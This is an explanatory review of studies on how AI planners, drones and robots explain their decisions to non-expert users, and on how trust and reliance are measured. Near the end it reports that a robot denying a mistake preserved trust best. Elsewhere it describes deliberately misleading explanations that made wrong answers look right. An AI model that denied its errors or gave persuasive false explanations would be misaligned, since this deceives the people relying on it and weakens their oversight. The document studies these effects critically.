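Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tested the new design on 78 online workers with no drone experience, who each watched one 90-second video, and on seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. In two of the videos, one drone correctly detected a person while another reported mist that wasn't there. Among the novices, 64% understood both events with short messages only, compared with 48% when the detailed boxes appeared. The paper reports no statistical test of this difference, and with 78 people spread over five videos, a few people's answers may account for it. The median workload score was 86 with short messages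 and 84.5 with the boxes, so shorter messages didn't make the task feel easier.

People often failed to notice the software's errors. When it mistook an object for a person, novices answered only 23% of questions about the mission correctly, compared with 62.5% in a video where it correctly detected mist. Experience did little to help, as five of the seven experienced participants also accepted the false sighting. More than 80% of novices checked the camera picture, or wanted to, when there was one event, but only about 20% checked both when there were two.

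Nobody in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's experiment watched without explanations, so it can't establish their conclusion that explanations made people more likely to accept errors. The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* describes experiments that compared using a planning agent with and without explanations designed for military commanders. People did better on a resource allocation task, and trusted the agent more, when they received explanations.

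Showing details only when confidence is low is also risky. The false mist report in the short-message video came with high confidence, so people got the least evidence about a report they especially needed to check. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also recommend giving priority to decisions that could endanger the mission, which is safer because it doesn't depend on the software detecting its own mistakes. They suggest showing at most four pieces of information, since participants correctly reported about four details on average. This is a rule of thumb because the study didn't compare different limits.

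A blinking icon appeared when a drone needed manual control. Six of the seven experienced participants noticed the failure and said they would take over. Someone who can't fly a drone would need an alert that names a person who can.

### Robots and people on a building site

A plan for several robots and people may also need a different explanation for each reader. Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues at the University of York developed COMPASS, which adjusts how a language model explains such plans (*Mind the Prompt*, 2026). In their main example, three robots and one worker lay foundations, install wiring and plumbing, and finish rooms.

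COMPASS chooses an explanation's level of detail, tone and format, but not the reasons it gives. It bases these choices on the user's role, an estimate of their attention and understanding, and the styles that similar users have accepted. In the plain-language account *How can LLMs learn to 'read the room'?*, Vazquez (2026) points out that an explanation someone can follow at 9 AM may be too complex for them at 6 PM.

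For each style option, COMPASS estimates the chance of acceptance, r, and then a value, V:

r = (accepted + 1) / (accepted + rejected + 2)

V = 5 + 15κr^0.88

Here κ is 1 if the option suits the user's estimated state, 0.75 if it partly does and 0.5 if it doesn't. In a demonstration, AI experts had accepted explanations written as paragraphs 29 times and rejected them 8 times. This gives a value of 16.9 when κ is 1. After more feedback, the totals were 34 acceptances and 57 rejections, and the value fell to 11.3. COMPASS then switched to step-by-step lists.

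The weakness of this approach is that people can accept an explanation without understanding it. A version that leaves out an awkward risk might be the most popular.

Thirty-two people, including 13 non-experts, rated an explanation, chose the style they preferred and rated a second explanation in that style. This tested whether people liked getting the style they asked for. It did not test whether COMPASS could detect tiredness, which the researchers assumed another program would do. On the construction task, 16 of the non-experts' 39 ratings went up, 13 went down and 10 stayed the same. On a farming task, 17 went up and 7 went down.

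In another test, five computer scientists guessed the intended reader of each explanation. They correctly identified the ones written for non-experts 37% of the time on the construction task and 23% on the farming task, no better than chance. Asking a language model to write for a non-expert may therefore not be enough.

Vazquez also asks how anyone can check a new explanation during a mission, when there is no approved text to compare it with. One way is to test each of the explanation's claims against the planning model instead.

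### Activities missing from a Mars rover's schedule

Users can watch what a vehicle does, but they may not notice what it has left out. NASA's Perseverance rover has a scheduler that places activities in order of priority and never moves one once it has a place, so there may be no room for a later activity. Agrawal and colleagues, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, built a tool called Crosscheck to explain why an activity is missing:

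1. It reruns the scheduler with different numbers of the highest-priority activities, halving the range each time, until it finds the point where the missing activity stops fitting.
2. For each constraint, such as the permitted start times or the use of the rover's arm, it finds the periods when the activity could run.
3. It looks for periods that satisfy several constraints together, checking pairs, then groups of three, and so on. The smallest group with no suitable period in common is the reason.
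4. If the activity passes all these checks, the tool looks for a problem with energy, heating or the rover's sleep.

It then suggests which constraints to relax. Suppose a drilling job has to start between 10:00 and 11:00, but another activity is using the arm until noon. Either constraint alone leaves time for drilling, but together they rule it out, like the goals in a goal conflict.

Crosscheck reruns the actual scheduler, so its explanations should be faithful, but the wording still matters. "There was no room left for drilling" is accurate, but "Drilling is impossible today" may be false, because the job might fit if the scheduler placed it earlier. The intended users are mission planners, who know what each constraint is for. A non-expert would also need to know the downsides of relaxing one.

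### When an explanation is worth the interruption

Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose explaining a recommendation only when the benefit outweighs the cost of interrupting. They use a game in which a player digs for treasure in a maze while drones search it and recommend where to go. The software calculates two differences:

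- D is the difference between the reward the player expects and the reward expected from the new recommendation.
- T measures how much the new route differs from the one the player expects, with changes near the player counting more.

It gives an explanation if

max(αD, βT, γD + κT) > C

where C is the cost of interrupting, and designers set the weights α, β, γ and κ for each task. (This κ is unrelated to the one in COMPASS.) If a truck's new route takes just as long as the old one but starts in the opposite direction, D is zero and T is large, so the driver may still get an explanation.

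The software can't observe what the player expects, so it assumes they expect whatever it last recommended. This is a reasonable guess for someone who understood that recommendation, but not for a non-expert who was already confused.

Ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction watched recordings of the game and rated how useful an explanation would be at each point where one could appear. On a scale of 1 to 5, explanations timed by the formula averaged 4.16. The same number of explanations at regular intervals averaged 2.74, and explanations on every turn averaged 2.34. This is good evidence that timing matters as well as frequency, though it comes from only a few specialists.

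The researchers then used the formula to time explanations for online players and analysed results from 91 people. Some saw a sentence comparing expected results, such as how many moves each path would take to reach a treasure. Others saw the evidence, a map showing the chances of finding treasure. A third group got recommendations without explanations.

| | Expected results | Evidence | No explanation |
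|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 83% | 73% | 71% |
| Treasures found | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Time per move | 1.35 seconds | 2.06 seconds | 1.90 seconds |
| Trust, out of 7 | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |

People who saw expected results followed the advice more often than those who saw the evidence, even though they trusted the system less. They also found more treasure, but only because the drones gave good advice. Luebbers and colleagues warn that showing expected results could make people rely too much on a less competent system, and they recommend showing evidence when the user may know better than the robot.

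### Detail under time pressure

It seems natural to give people less detail when they are in a hurry. Kumar, Keidar and Edan (2024), in *Levels of explanation*, tested this with 60 engineering students who steered a robot around obstacles in a simulated clinic. Half had 70 seconds for each obstacle and half had no limit. Everyone tried three levels of explanation:

- High: eight instructions, one at a time, such as "Turn left 90 degrees".
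- Medium: four instructions, one at a time, each combining two movements.
- Low: one sentence at the start, listing all the turns.

Both groups did worst with the low level, taking longer, hitting more obstacles, making more wrong movements and asking for more help. Without a time limit, students made fewer errors with the high level than with the medium one. The researchers expected the medium level to work best with a time limit, but found no significant difference between the medium and high levels.

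In the drone study, extra detail came with poorer understanding, probably more because of competing information than because of the detail itself. The people watching drones had to read about two events at once, while the students received one instruction at a time and needed each one for their next movement. The students had also all programmed robots before, and their instructions explained what to do, not why, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much reasoning a non-expert can absorb in a hurry.

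Passengers in automated cars are closer to ordinary users. *The value of real-time automated explanations in stochastic planning* (Goldman, Bustin and colleagues, 2025) describes an online study with 800 participants that tested explanations generated by software during simulated drives. People who received the explanations reported significantly less misunderstanding than those who saw only a changing display of the drive.

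Other benefits depended on the person. Understanding rose among people who had used driver-assistance features, and among newcomers who didn't already distrust them. Trust rose only in a narrower group, including people over 60 who had used such features and didn't distrust them. These group results are less certain than the overall result, because checking many groups makes chance findings more likely. They also give little reason to expect explanations during a drive to win over newcomers who already distrust these features.

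### One delivery from start to finish

Suppose a dispatcher with no training in planning supervises several trucks. One truck, T2, sets out for the grocer and then the butcher, as originally planned, but the road between the two shops closes while it is on its way. This timeline applies the findings to that mission, though nobody has tested the whole sequence with non-experts.

| Minute | What happens | What the dispatcher sees |
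|---|---|---|
| Before loading | The plan is ready | "T2 will deliver the cereals by minute 15 and the meat by minute 32, if the road from the grocer to the butcher stays open." |
| 3–10 | T2 drives as planned | T2's position and expected arrival times, with no messages |
| 10 | The road from the grocer to the butcher closes | "The road from the grocer to the butcher has closed. T2 will deliver the cereals, then go back and take the bridge. The meat will be 15 minutes late but will stay cold." |
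| 11 | Another truck falls two minutes behind | A new arrival time for that truck, with no message |
| 25 | A sensor shows that T2's refrigeration is off, but the sensor may be faulty | "T2's refrigeration may have just stopped. Ask the driver to check the gauge without stopping. The meat should still reach the butcher in time, with one minute to spare." |
| 47 | T2 finishes | "T2 made both deliveries. It finished 15 minutes late because of the closed road. The refrigeration was working and the sensor was faulty." |

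The software sends the message at minute 10 without being asked because both the route and the arrival time have changed. The other truck's delay is too small to justify another interruption so soon afterwards. At minute 25, the software can't determine with confidence what has happened, so it gives the dispatcher something to check.

The dispatcher may also ask at minute 10 why T2 doesn't turn round immediately. The software can work out the answer in advance, while it prepares the message: "The meat would arrive eight minutes sooner, but the cereals would be 56 minutes later." The dispatcher may know that the butcher closes at minute 40, which isn't in the planning model. In that case, turning round is the only way to deliver the meat today.

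## Testing whether an explanation worked

Nobody knows whether a real dispatcher would understand the messages in that timeline or make better decisions because of them. Testing this requires choosing what counts as success. Chakraborti and colleagues define an explanation as something that lets the user verify a property of the plan, such as that it has a lower cost than the user's foil. They also describe the user as asking questions until satisfied. But a dispatcher can be satisfied without having verified anything, so satisfaction and understanding need separate tests.

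| Measure | How to collect it | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Check each claim against the planning model | Whether the explanation is true of the planner | People may misunderstand a true explanation |
| Comprehension | Ask questions that have right answers | Whether people took in the facts and what follows from them | People can copy answers from the text |
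| Prediction | Ask what the planner will do in a new case | Whether people know how the planner behaves | People study the explanation more closely than they would at work |
| Decision quality | Compare people's decisions with the best ones | Whether user and planner do well together | A good planner makes every user look good |
| Time and mental effort | Time each decision and ask how demanding it was | What the explanation costs the user | A quick decision may be a careless one |
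| Satisfaction | Ask people to rate the explanation | Whether people like it | People may like an empty explanation just as much |
| Reported trust | Ask people how much they trust the planner | What people expect of the planner | High trust in a bad planner is a failure |
| Reliance | Record which sound and flawed plans people accept | Whether people can tell them apart | The overall acceptance rate hides both kinds of mistake |

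### Testing what people understood

Faithfulness is the only one of these measures that needs no participants. Software can test it by changing the planning model or the policy's environment, as in the behavioural tests of generated text. The result does not show how a reader will interpret the explanation.

Comprehension questions reveal little about understanding when the explanation contains the answers, as it often did in the PlanVerb survey. A stricter method is to test people without the explanation. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people chose the best age for someone to start claiming US Social Security, the state pension. They practised on ten cases, seeing the right answer after each, and then took a test of ten new cases without help.

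During practice, a third of the participants also got informative explanations, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. Another third got empty explanations, for example that filing at 70 would pay this person the most in the long run. The rest got none. In the test, the informative group was wrong by an average of 2.52 years, the empty group by 3.05 and the group without explanations by 2.87. The informative group did significantly better than the empty group (p = 0.0025), but the difference between it and the group without explanations could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The informative group also earned larger bonuses than both other groups, under a formula that gave partial credit for near misses.

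Prediction questions test whether people can apply what they have learned about the planner. For example, a researcher could ask the dispatcher what the planner will do if T2 breaks down. But good predictions don't guarantee good decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared people's predictions with their decisions, using a simulated AI that judged whether plates of food were high in fat. Some explanations showed four similar plates, and others listed the main ingredients.

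| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's decision (183 people) | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people making predictions | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making their own decisions (65 people) | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction test did not detect the most important difference, how well people caught the AI's mistakes. The people making decisions also preferred the explanations that left them worse at catching those mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people predicting the AI's decisions have to study the explanation, while people making their own decisions can skip it.

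Watching people closely can change the result. When the researchers asked eleven people to think aloud while deciding, their preferences were similar to those of the prediction group. A dispatcher with an interviewer in the room may likewise read explanations more carefully than during normal work.

### Measuring decisions, time and effort

Decision quality is closer to what a dispatcher's employer cares about. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) measured it in a mission-planning task by having people decide whether to execute or abort a planned trajectory and checking each choice against the correct one.

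Testing whether an explanation worked requires comparing people who received it with people who received none. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using a treasure hunt on 24 maps. People who could see a whole map wrote directions for a partner who could see only the nearby squares. Software scored the directions by simulating a partner who followed them, and the researchers chose one good, one medium and one bad set of directions for each map.

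The 150 people who received messages took about eight fewer steps on average than the 50 who received none. Each improvement in quality, from bad to medium or medium to good, saved nearly four steps. Other participants consistently rated the better messages as more helpful, but the number of steps saved varied a lot between maps, so the ratings didn't show where better directions saved the most steps. The messages were also written by people and gave directions rather than reasons for a planner's choice.

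The time people take and the mental effort they report are hard to interpret by themselves. A dispatcher who takes longer or works harder may be confused or may be checking the plan properly. Researchers often measure mental effort with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six ratings, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used a language-model assistant for everyday tasks such as booking flights. Those who could edit its plans reported more mental demand and frustration, and on average their edits made the plans slightly worse. The effort ratings alone couldn't have shown that the extra effort didn't improve the plans.

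### Why satisfaction and trust can't stand in for understanding

In the Social Security experiment, people were equally satisfied with the agent whether its explanations were informative or empty. Their satisfaction also had almost no relationship with test scores (r = −0.07 with error size). People who did well on the test rated the practice session higher, so a good rating may reflect a person's success more than the quality of the explanation. In the 180-person simplification study, the longest explanation also satisfied about as many readers as the shortest.

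In a larger comparison from the Georgia Institute of Technology, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, had 286 online workers answer 14 multiple-choice questions about imaginary people's preferences and actions. A virtual assistant suggested an answer to each question, was wrong on five, and gave one of seven kinds of explanation or none. Participants then completed a 30-item questionnaire rating how well they had understood the assistant and how useful its explanations were.

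These ratings correlated with trust (ρ = 0.56) but only weakly with accuracy (ρ = 0.15). Squaring the correlations suggests that the ratings account for roughly 31% of the variation in trust and 2% in accuracy. The kind of explanation affected the ratings, with descriptions of what would have changed the answer scoring 177 out of 210 and tables of probabilities scoring 145. But the kind of explanation had no significant effect on trust, accuracy, speed or how often people followed the advice.

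Silva and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that explainability improves performance, because people who found the questions easy may also have found the explanations clear. But each group had only about 36 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from some kinds of explanation. The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand, so there was no real decision process for them to be faithful to.

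Ratings of trust and satisfaction can be almost perfectly correlated without showing whether anyone understood the explanations. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot guide dog that used a language model to announce obstacles and turns in eight words or fewer. Twelve people followed it along a hallway, two of them blind or visually impaired and ten sighted but wearing eye masks. After each walk, they rated their trust in the robot and their satisfaction with its explanations.

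The two scores correlated at 0.949, and Young and colleagues conclude that better explanations are critical for increasing trust. But each person gave both ratings right after the same walk, so a smooth walk or a good mood would have raised both. Every version of the robot gave explanations, and nobody tested whether participants knew where it was going or why.

The highest-rated version described both the obstacles and the route, and it sometimes announced turns that weren't there. Both participants who were blind or visually impaired said that the robot's definite wording made them trust it more, and one said it "wasn't guessing". But the wording can be just as definite when an announcement is false.

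Satisfaction is still worth measuring because people may stop reading explanations they dislike, but it is a mistake to treat it as evidence of something else. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, measured decision support by whether people agreed with statements such as "The explanation helped me make a better decision." Their actual decisions would have been better evidence of whether the explanations helped.

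### Ten plans, four of them flawed

To illustrate reliance with numbers, suppose a dispatcher reviews ten plans without explanations, then ten similar plans with them. Each set has six sound plans and four flawed ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Plans accepted | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Sound plans accepted | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Flawed plans accepted | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
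| Correct decisions | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Accepting a flawed plan is over-reliance, and rejecting a sound one is under-reliance. With explanations, the dispatcher's over-reliance falls from 75% to 25%, and under-reliance stays at zero. Reported trust might also fall, say from six to five on a seven-point scale, because the dispatcher has now noticed three bad plans. A company that judged by trust or by the number of plans accepted would think the explanations had failed.

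The acceptance rate can't distinguish this dispatcher from one who has simply become suspicious. Someone who accepts four sound plans and three flawed ones has also accepted seven, but has made only five correct decisions. The share of correct decisions, however, depends on how many of the plans are sound. If nine in ten are sound, a user who accepts everything without reading it gets 90% right. Researchers should therefore report the results for sound and flawed plans separately.

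Some researchers also ask people for their own answer before showing them the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two measures based on this:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switched to the right answer, out of those where they were wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people kept their right answer, out of those where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

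These measures leave out cases where the user and the AI agreed from the start, so they show more clearly whether the advice changed anyone's mind. But non-experts may rarely solve a complex planning task correctly alone, which leaves few cases for measuring self-reliance. Answering before seeing the advice can also make people think harder. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people decided most accurately when they had to commit to an answer first.

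### Common faults in these studies

A test that shows people only correct plans can't detect over-reliance, because people who trust plans too readily will look like good judges. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people were right about whether to trust the plan 75–97% of the time when the assistant's original plan was sound, but only 3–27% of the time when it was flawed.

Testing on a single task is risky because explanations may help on one task and not another, as the treasure maps showed. Some studies also omit their most important measurement. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), participants rated their trust in a planner before reading its explanation, but the researchers didn't ask them at that point whether they would accept its plan, so they couldn't compare reliance before and after the explanation.

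Excluding participants can make explanations look more effective than they are. Fouilhé and colleagues compared a language-model interface with templates, but kept only people who finished the study, found at least one achievable set of goals and used the explanation interface, so the results describe people who managed to use the software. *Plan-Then-Execute* recruited 347 people and kept 248. Most of the people excluded had failed an attention check, but the researchers also removed four for producing too many low-quality plans, although plan quality was one of the outcomes they were studying. Such rules remove careless participants, but they can also remove the confused people whom explanations are supposed to help.

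Online workers often stand in for real users. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found that 20 had used lay people or online workers. These participants are non-experts, but they don't have a dispatcher's local knowledge or responsibility for the meat. Results from stand-ins can mislead. In the guide-dog study, sighted people in eye masks found the most frequent announcements excessive, but the two blind or visually impaired participants did not.

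### A study to isolate complexity

Few studies can show whether explanations become less useful as tasks get harder. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers seldom account for task difficulty when they measure reliance. Studies that do compare easy and hard tasks may also change something else. In *Guided By AI* (2024), people trusted the AI less on hard tasks, but it was also less accurate on them. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, two of the three complex tasks came with flawed plans, compared with one of the three simple tasks.

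A better study would test the same explanation method at three levels of task difficulty, with one group at each level that gets explanations and one that doesn't. It would assign people to the six groups at random.

| Design choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| Every task has five stops, with two, four or eight interacting constraints | If the number of stops changed too, nobody could tell which change mattered |
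| The same software writes every explanation | Better wording at one level could look like an effect of difficulty |
| Half the people at each level get no explanation | Harder plans are harder to judge with or without one |
| Each person works at only one level | Someone who catches a flaw in an easy plan may be more suspicious of the next hard one |
| Everyone judges 12 plans, of which four are flawed | The planner is equally reliable at every level |
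| The same kinds of flaw appear at every level | Some flaws are easier to spot than others |
| Nobody has a tight time limit | Time pressure is a separate kind of difficulty |
| Everyone earns a bonus for correct decisions | People have a reason to check the plans |
| A final test asks about new cases, without explanations | It shows what people learned |

The table varies constraints because length alone may be a poor measure of difficulty. In the treasure hunt, people wrote longer directions for maps with more dead ends and narrow corridors, but not for longer routes. The middle level would help show whether any benefit fades gradually or disappears suddenly.

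The groups without explanations matter because people may rely more on AI from the start when a task is harder, as *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) points out. These groups also show whether the three levels differ in difficulty. The researchers could confirm this by having people rate a statement from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022): "I found this task difficult without the AI." For the groups without explanations, "without the AI" would become "without an explanation".

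The main outcome should be the share of correct decisions, reported overall and separately for sound and flawed plans. The researchers should choose this outcome before collecting data. If they tested eight unrelated measures and explanations affected none of them, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of at least one significant result.

The sample has to be large because the question is about a change in the benefit. Suppose explanations raise accuracy by 15 percentage points on the easiest tasks and by 5 on the hardest. The change, δ, is 10 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation, σ, of 20 points, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

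n = 4(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ² = 4 × 7.84 × 400 / 100 ≈ 126

With about 125 people in each of six groups, or 750 in total, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Testing for a 10-point benefit at just one level would need half as many people per group. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had an average of 309 participants. Split among six groups, a sample of that size could reliably detect only a change of about 16 points or more. The standard deviation used here is a guess, so a pilot study should check it.

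The analysis should include everyone assigned to a group, even those who leave early. Suppose 100 people start the hardest tasks with explanations, and the 70 who finish get 80% of their decisions right. Of 100 people without explanations, 95 finish and get 72% right. Among those who finish, explanations seem to add eight percentage points. But if the others left before judging any plans, and each missing decision counts as a failure, the scores are 56% with explanations and 68% without. Counting missing decisions as failures is harsh, so the researchers should report both results, along with how many people left each group and when.

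Online workers could make up most of the sample. The researchers should then repeat the hardest level with about 126 working dispatchers, giving explanations to half of them. That would be enough to detect a 10-point benefit among dispatchers, if their scores vary by a similar amount.

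## How trust changes as tasks get harder

A dispatcher with two deliveries can check the planner's work in a minute or two, even without an explanation. With ten deliveries, the dispatcher probably can't check it without help. Explanations are therefore likely to be more useful on harder tasks, because they can help users check plans they couldn't otherwise assess. They are also likely to be more dangerous, because those users would struggle to spot a bad plan that comes with a convincing explanation.

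It is hard to tell which effect is stronger, because few studies separate difficulty from other differences between tasks.

### When a plan is worth checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats reliance as a choice between checking an AI's answer and simply accepting it. People tend to check when the likely benefit outweighs the effort, though they need not weigh the two consciously.

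A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. Let q be the chance that a plan is flawed, L the time lost by accepting a flawed plan, and c the time it takes to check. If a check always catches the flaw, checking is worthwhile when

qL > c

Suppose one plan in ten is flawed and each flawed plan wastes an hour. The expected loss per plan, qL, is then six minutes, so the dispatcher should check any plan that takes less than six minutes to check.

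| Route | Explanation | Time to check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stops | None | 2 minutes | Yes |
| Two stops | Clear | 1 minute | Yes |
| Ten stops | None | 40 minutes | No |
| Ten stops | Hard to follow | 30 minutes | No |
| Ten stops | Clear | 4 minutes | Yes |

In this example, an explanation changes the dispatcher's decision only when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. This may be why many earlier experiments found that explanations didn't reduce over-reliance. In those experiments, checking the explanation often took about as much effort as doing the task.

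The dispatcher has to guess q, and the guess depends on how much they trust the planner. A dispatcher who thinks only one plan in thirty is flawed will spend at most two minutes on checking, so even the clear explanation takes too long. An explanation can make checking easier, which lowers c, or make the planner seem more reliable, which lowers the dispatcher's estimate of q and makes checking less likely.

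### Mazes of three sizes

The researchers tested their argument on 340 people recruited online, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Half the participants saw only the suggestion, and the other half also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

Without the path, people accepted significantly more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on small ones. The next table shows how much the path reduced this over-reliance. The figures are in the units of the researchers' statistical model, not percentages.

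| Maze | Reduction in over-reliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Small (10 × 10) | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium (25 × 25) | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Large (50 × 50) | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |

Only the reduction on large mazes is clearly greater than zero. The estimates grow with the size of the maze, which fits the argument, but their intervals overlap. The researchers had no hypothesis about how the reductions would differ, and different people worked on the large mazes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the path helped on large mazes, but weaker evidence that it helped more there than on smaller ones.

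Further experiments tested the other parts of the argument. Another 170 people got the path as a list of words, such as "left, up, right", which they had to trace on the maze themselves. They accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people given no explanation, whatever the size of the maze. When the path turned blue after going through a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. In an experiment with 114 people, a bonus of 50 cents for each correct answer reduced over-reliance more than a bonus of one cent. The highlighted path again helped on large mazes.

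These results concern reliance rather than trust. The researchers deliberately left out information that might affect trust, such as how often the AI was right. They also gave people an unusually good kind of explanation, because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves the answer is correct.

An explanation rarely proves that a plan is the best one. A dispatcher can use a list of arrival times to check that ten deliveries all meet their deadlines, but no list of that length can prove that none of the millions of other delivery sequences is quicker. The arrival times are also only as accurate as the planning model.

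### Misleading explanations on hard questions

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studies explanations that make wrong answers look right. More than 200 people rated their trust in an AI's answers to questions on subjects such as medicine, business and mathematics. Correct answers came with sound explanations and wrong answers with misleading ones.

| Difficulty of question | Trust with a misleading explanation, out of 7 | Trust with a sound explanation, out of 7 | Difference |
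|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.69 | 4.98 | 1.29 in favour of sound |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | 0.09 in favour of sound |
| High | 4.73 | 4.53 | 0.20 in favour of misleading |

(The medium and high figures for sound explanations follow from the published regression.)

On easy questions, people trusted correct answers with sound explanations 1.29 points more than wrong answers with misleading ones. On hard questions, they trusted the wrong answers slightly more, by a fifth of a point (p = 0.009). The loss of the 1.29-point advantage matters more than this small reversal. Between easy and hard questions, trust in wrong answers rose by about a point, while trust in correct answers fell by almost half a point.

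Participants were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones when they used their own knowledge. When they said they had judged an answer by what they already knew, their average trust was 5.76 for correct answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. When they said they had judged it by the explanation, the averages were 4.59 and 4.53, too close to distinguish. Participants named the explanation as their reason about 65% of the time. Non-experts are likely to depend on the explanation even more as tasks move further from what they know.

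These figures are hard to apply directly to planners. The misleading explanations were deliberately persuasive, whereas a planner's mistakes are usually accidental. The answer and the explanation changed together, so the comparison can't show how much of the trust came from the explanation. About three-quarters of the ratings were for wrong answers, a far higher share than would be acceptable from a working planner. Fan and colleagues also measured trust in answers to separate questions, not in plans.

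People also trusted the wrong answers more than the correct ones in medicine and business, but less in mathematics and logic (3.95 against 4.98). Planning resembles both groups. A dispatcher might notice that a route doesn't make sense, but would probably accept a false claim about how long meat keeps.

The maze experiments are compatible with the findings of Fan and colleagues. A bad explanation of a large maze contained a visible mistake, and looking for it was much easier than solving the maze, but people who didn't know the subject of a hard question could check little in a misleading explanation. An explanation of a difficult plan can resemble either one. A dispatcher who is told "This is the best route for today's deliveries" has nothing to check. If the explanation is "The tightest delivery is the seventh, which arrives two minutes before the shop closes if the bridge is open", the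 dispatcher has a time and a fact to look up.

### Does difficulty itself change trust?

Task difficulty may change how much people trust a system even if the system explains nothing. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) had 54 people build a pyramid of ten blocks with a robot. The person and the robot took turns placing blocks with the same robotic arm. People looked directly at the blocks at the easiest level, saw them only through cameras at the middle level, and saw inverted camera images at the hardest level.

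Guo and colleagues found that people trusted the robot more after the hardest level than after the easiest. The difference was only just significant in a questionnaire (p = 0.049) and somewhat clearer in an economic game that measured trust through behaviour (p = 0.021). The robot performed consistently throughout, but at the hardest level people took about seven times as long as it did to place a block, so it may have seemed more capable by comparison. At this level, people whose workload rose more tended to trust the robot less, so feeling overloaded doesn't automatically make someone trust a machine.

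A delivery experiment suggests the opposite. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 16 people who supervised robots carrying medicine around a simulated hospital. Each person made 60 deliveries, some to one room and some to several. They could let the robot deliver by itself or steer it by remote control. When it worked by itself, the robot succeeded 75% of the time, however many rooms it had to visit.

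The researchers used a statistical model to infer from these choices whether each person's trust was high or low. People let the robot work alone on all of the simple deliveries and 91% of the complex ones when their trust was high, compared with 51% and 46% when it was low. They were a little more cautious about complex deliveries, although the robot was equally reliable on both.

The scoring makes it hard to say which choices were well calibrated. When the robot worked alone, it earned 50 points for a successful delivery and lost 100 for a failure. It succeeded 75% of the time, so it averaged 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points per delivery. Steering it earned 30. Judged by points alone, steering was always the better choice, even on simple deliveries, but it took more effort and nobody told people the success rate in advance.

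Guo and colleagues made the person's own part of the work harder, while Mangalindan and colleagues gave the robot what looked like a harder job. A ten-stop plan does both, since it is harder for the dispatcher to work out and the planner seems more likely to fail at it. We can't predict from either experiment which impression will be stronger.

### Explaining a failure or a refusal

Mangalindan and colleagues also studied how trust changed after a robot failed. Some robots briefly explained the cause, such as "I mixed up the room numbers, causing the wrong delivery." Others explained the cause in more detail and described how staff were fixing the problem. Others apologised and promised to do better, or denied making a mistake.

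| Robot's message | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Denial | 88% | 0% |

Short explanations were better at preserving trust, and long ones were better at restoring it. These estimates are rough because the experiment had only 16 participants. The long messages also promised a remedy, which may have helped rather than their length. The statistical model used a single effect for each message across simple and complex deliveries, so the experiment can't show whether people need longer explanations when harder tasks fail.

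Denying a mistake preserved trust best, which is a good reason not to choose explanations by how much trust they produce. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot did make the mistake.

A robot can also lose people's trust when it has done nothing wrong. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot that refused a request for help halfway through. It was helping someone leave the building, but the player couldn't see this. Half the players got the message "I'm busy," while the other half learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. In both cases, the robot became available again 30 seconds later.

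| Average trust, out of 10 | "I'm busy" | With the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

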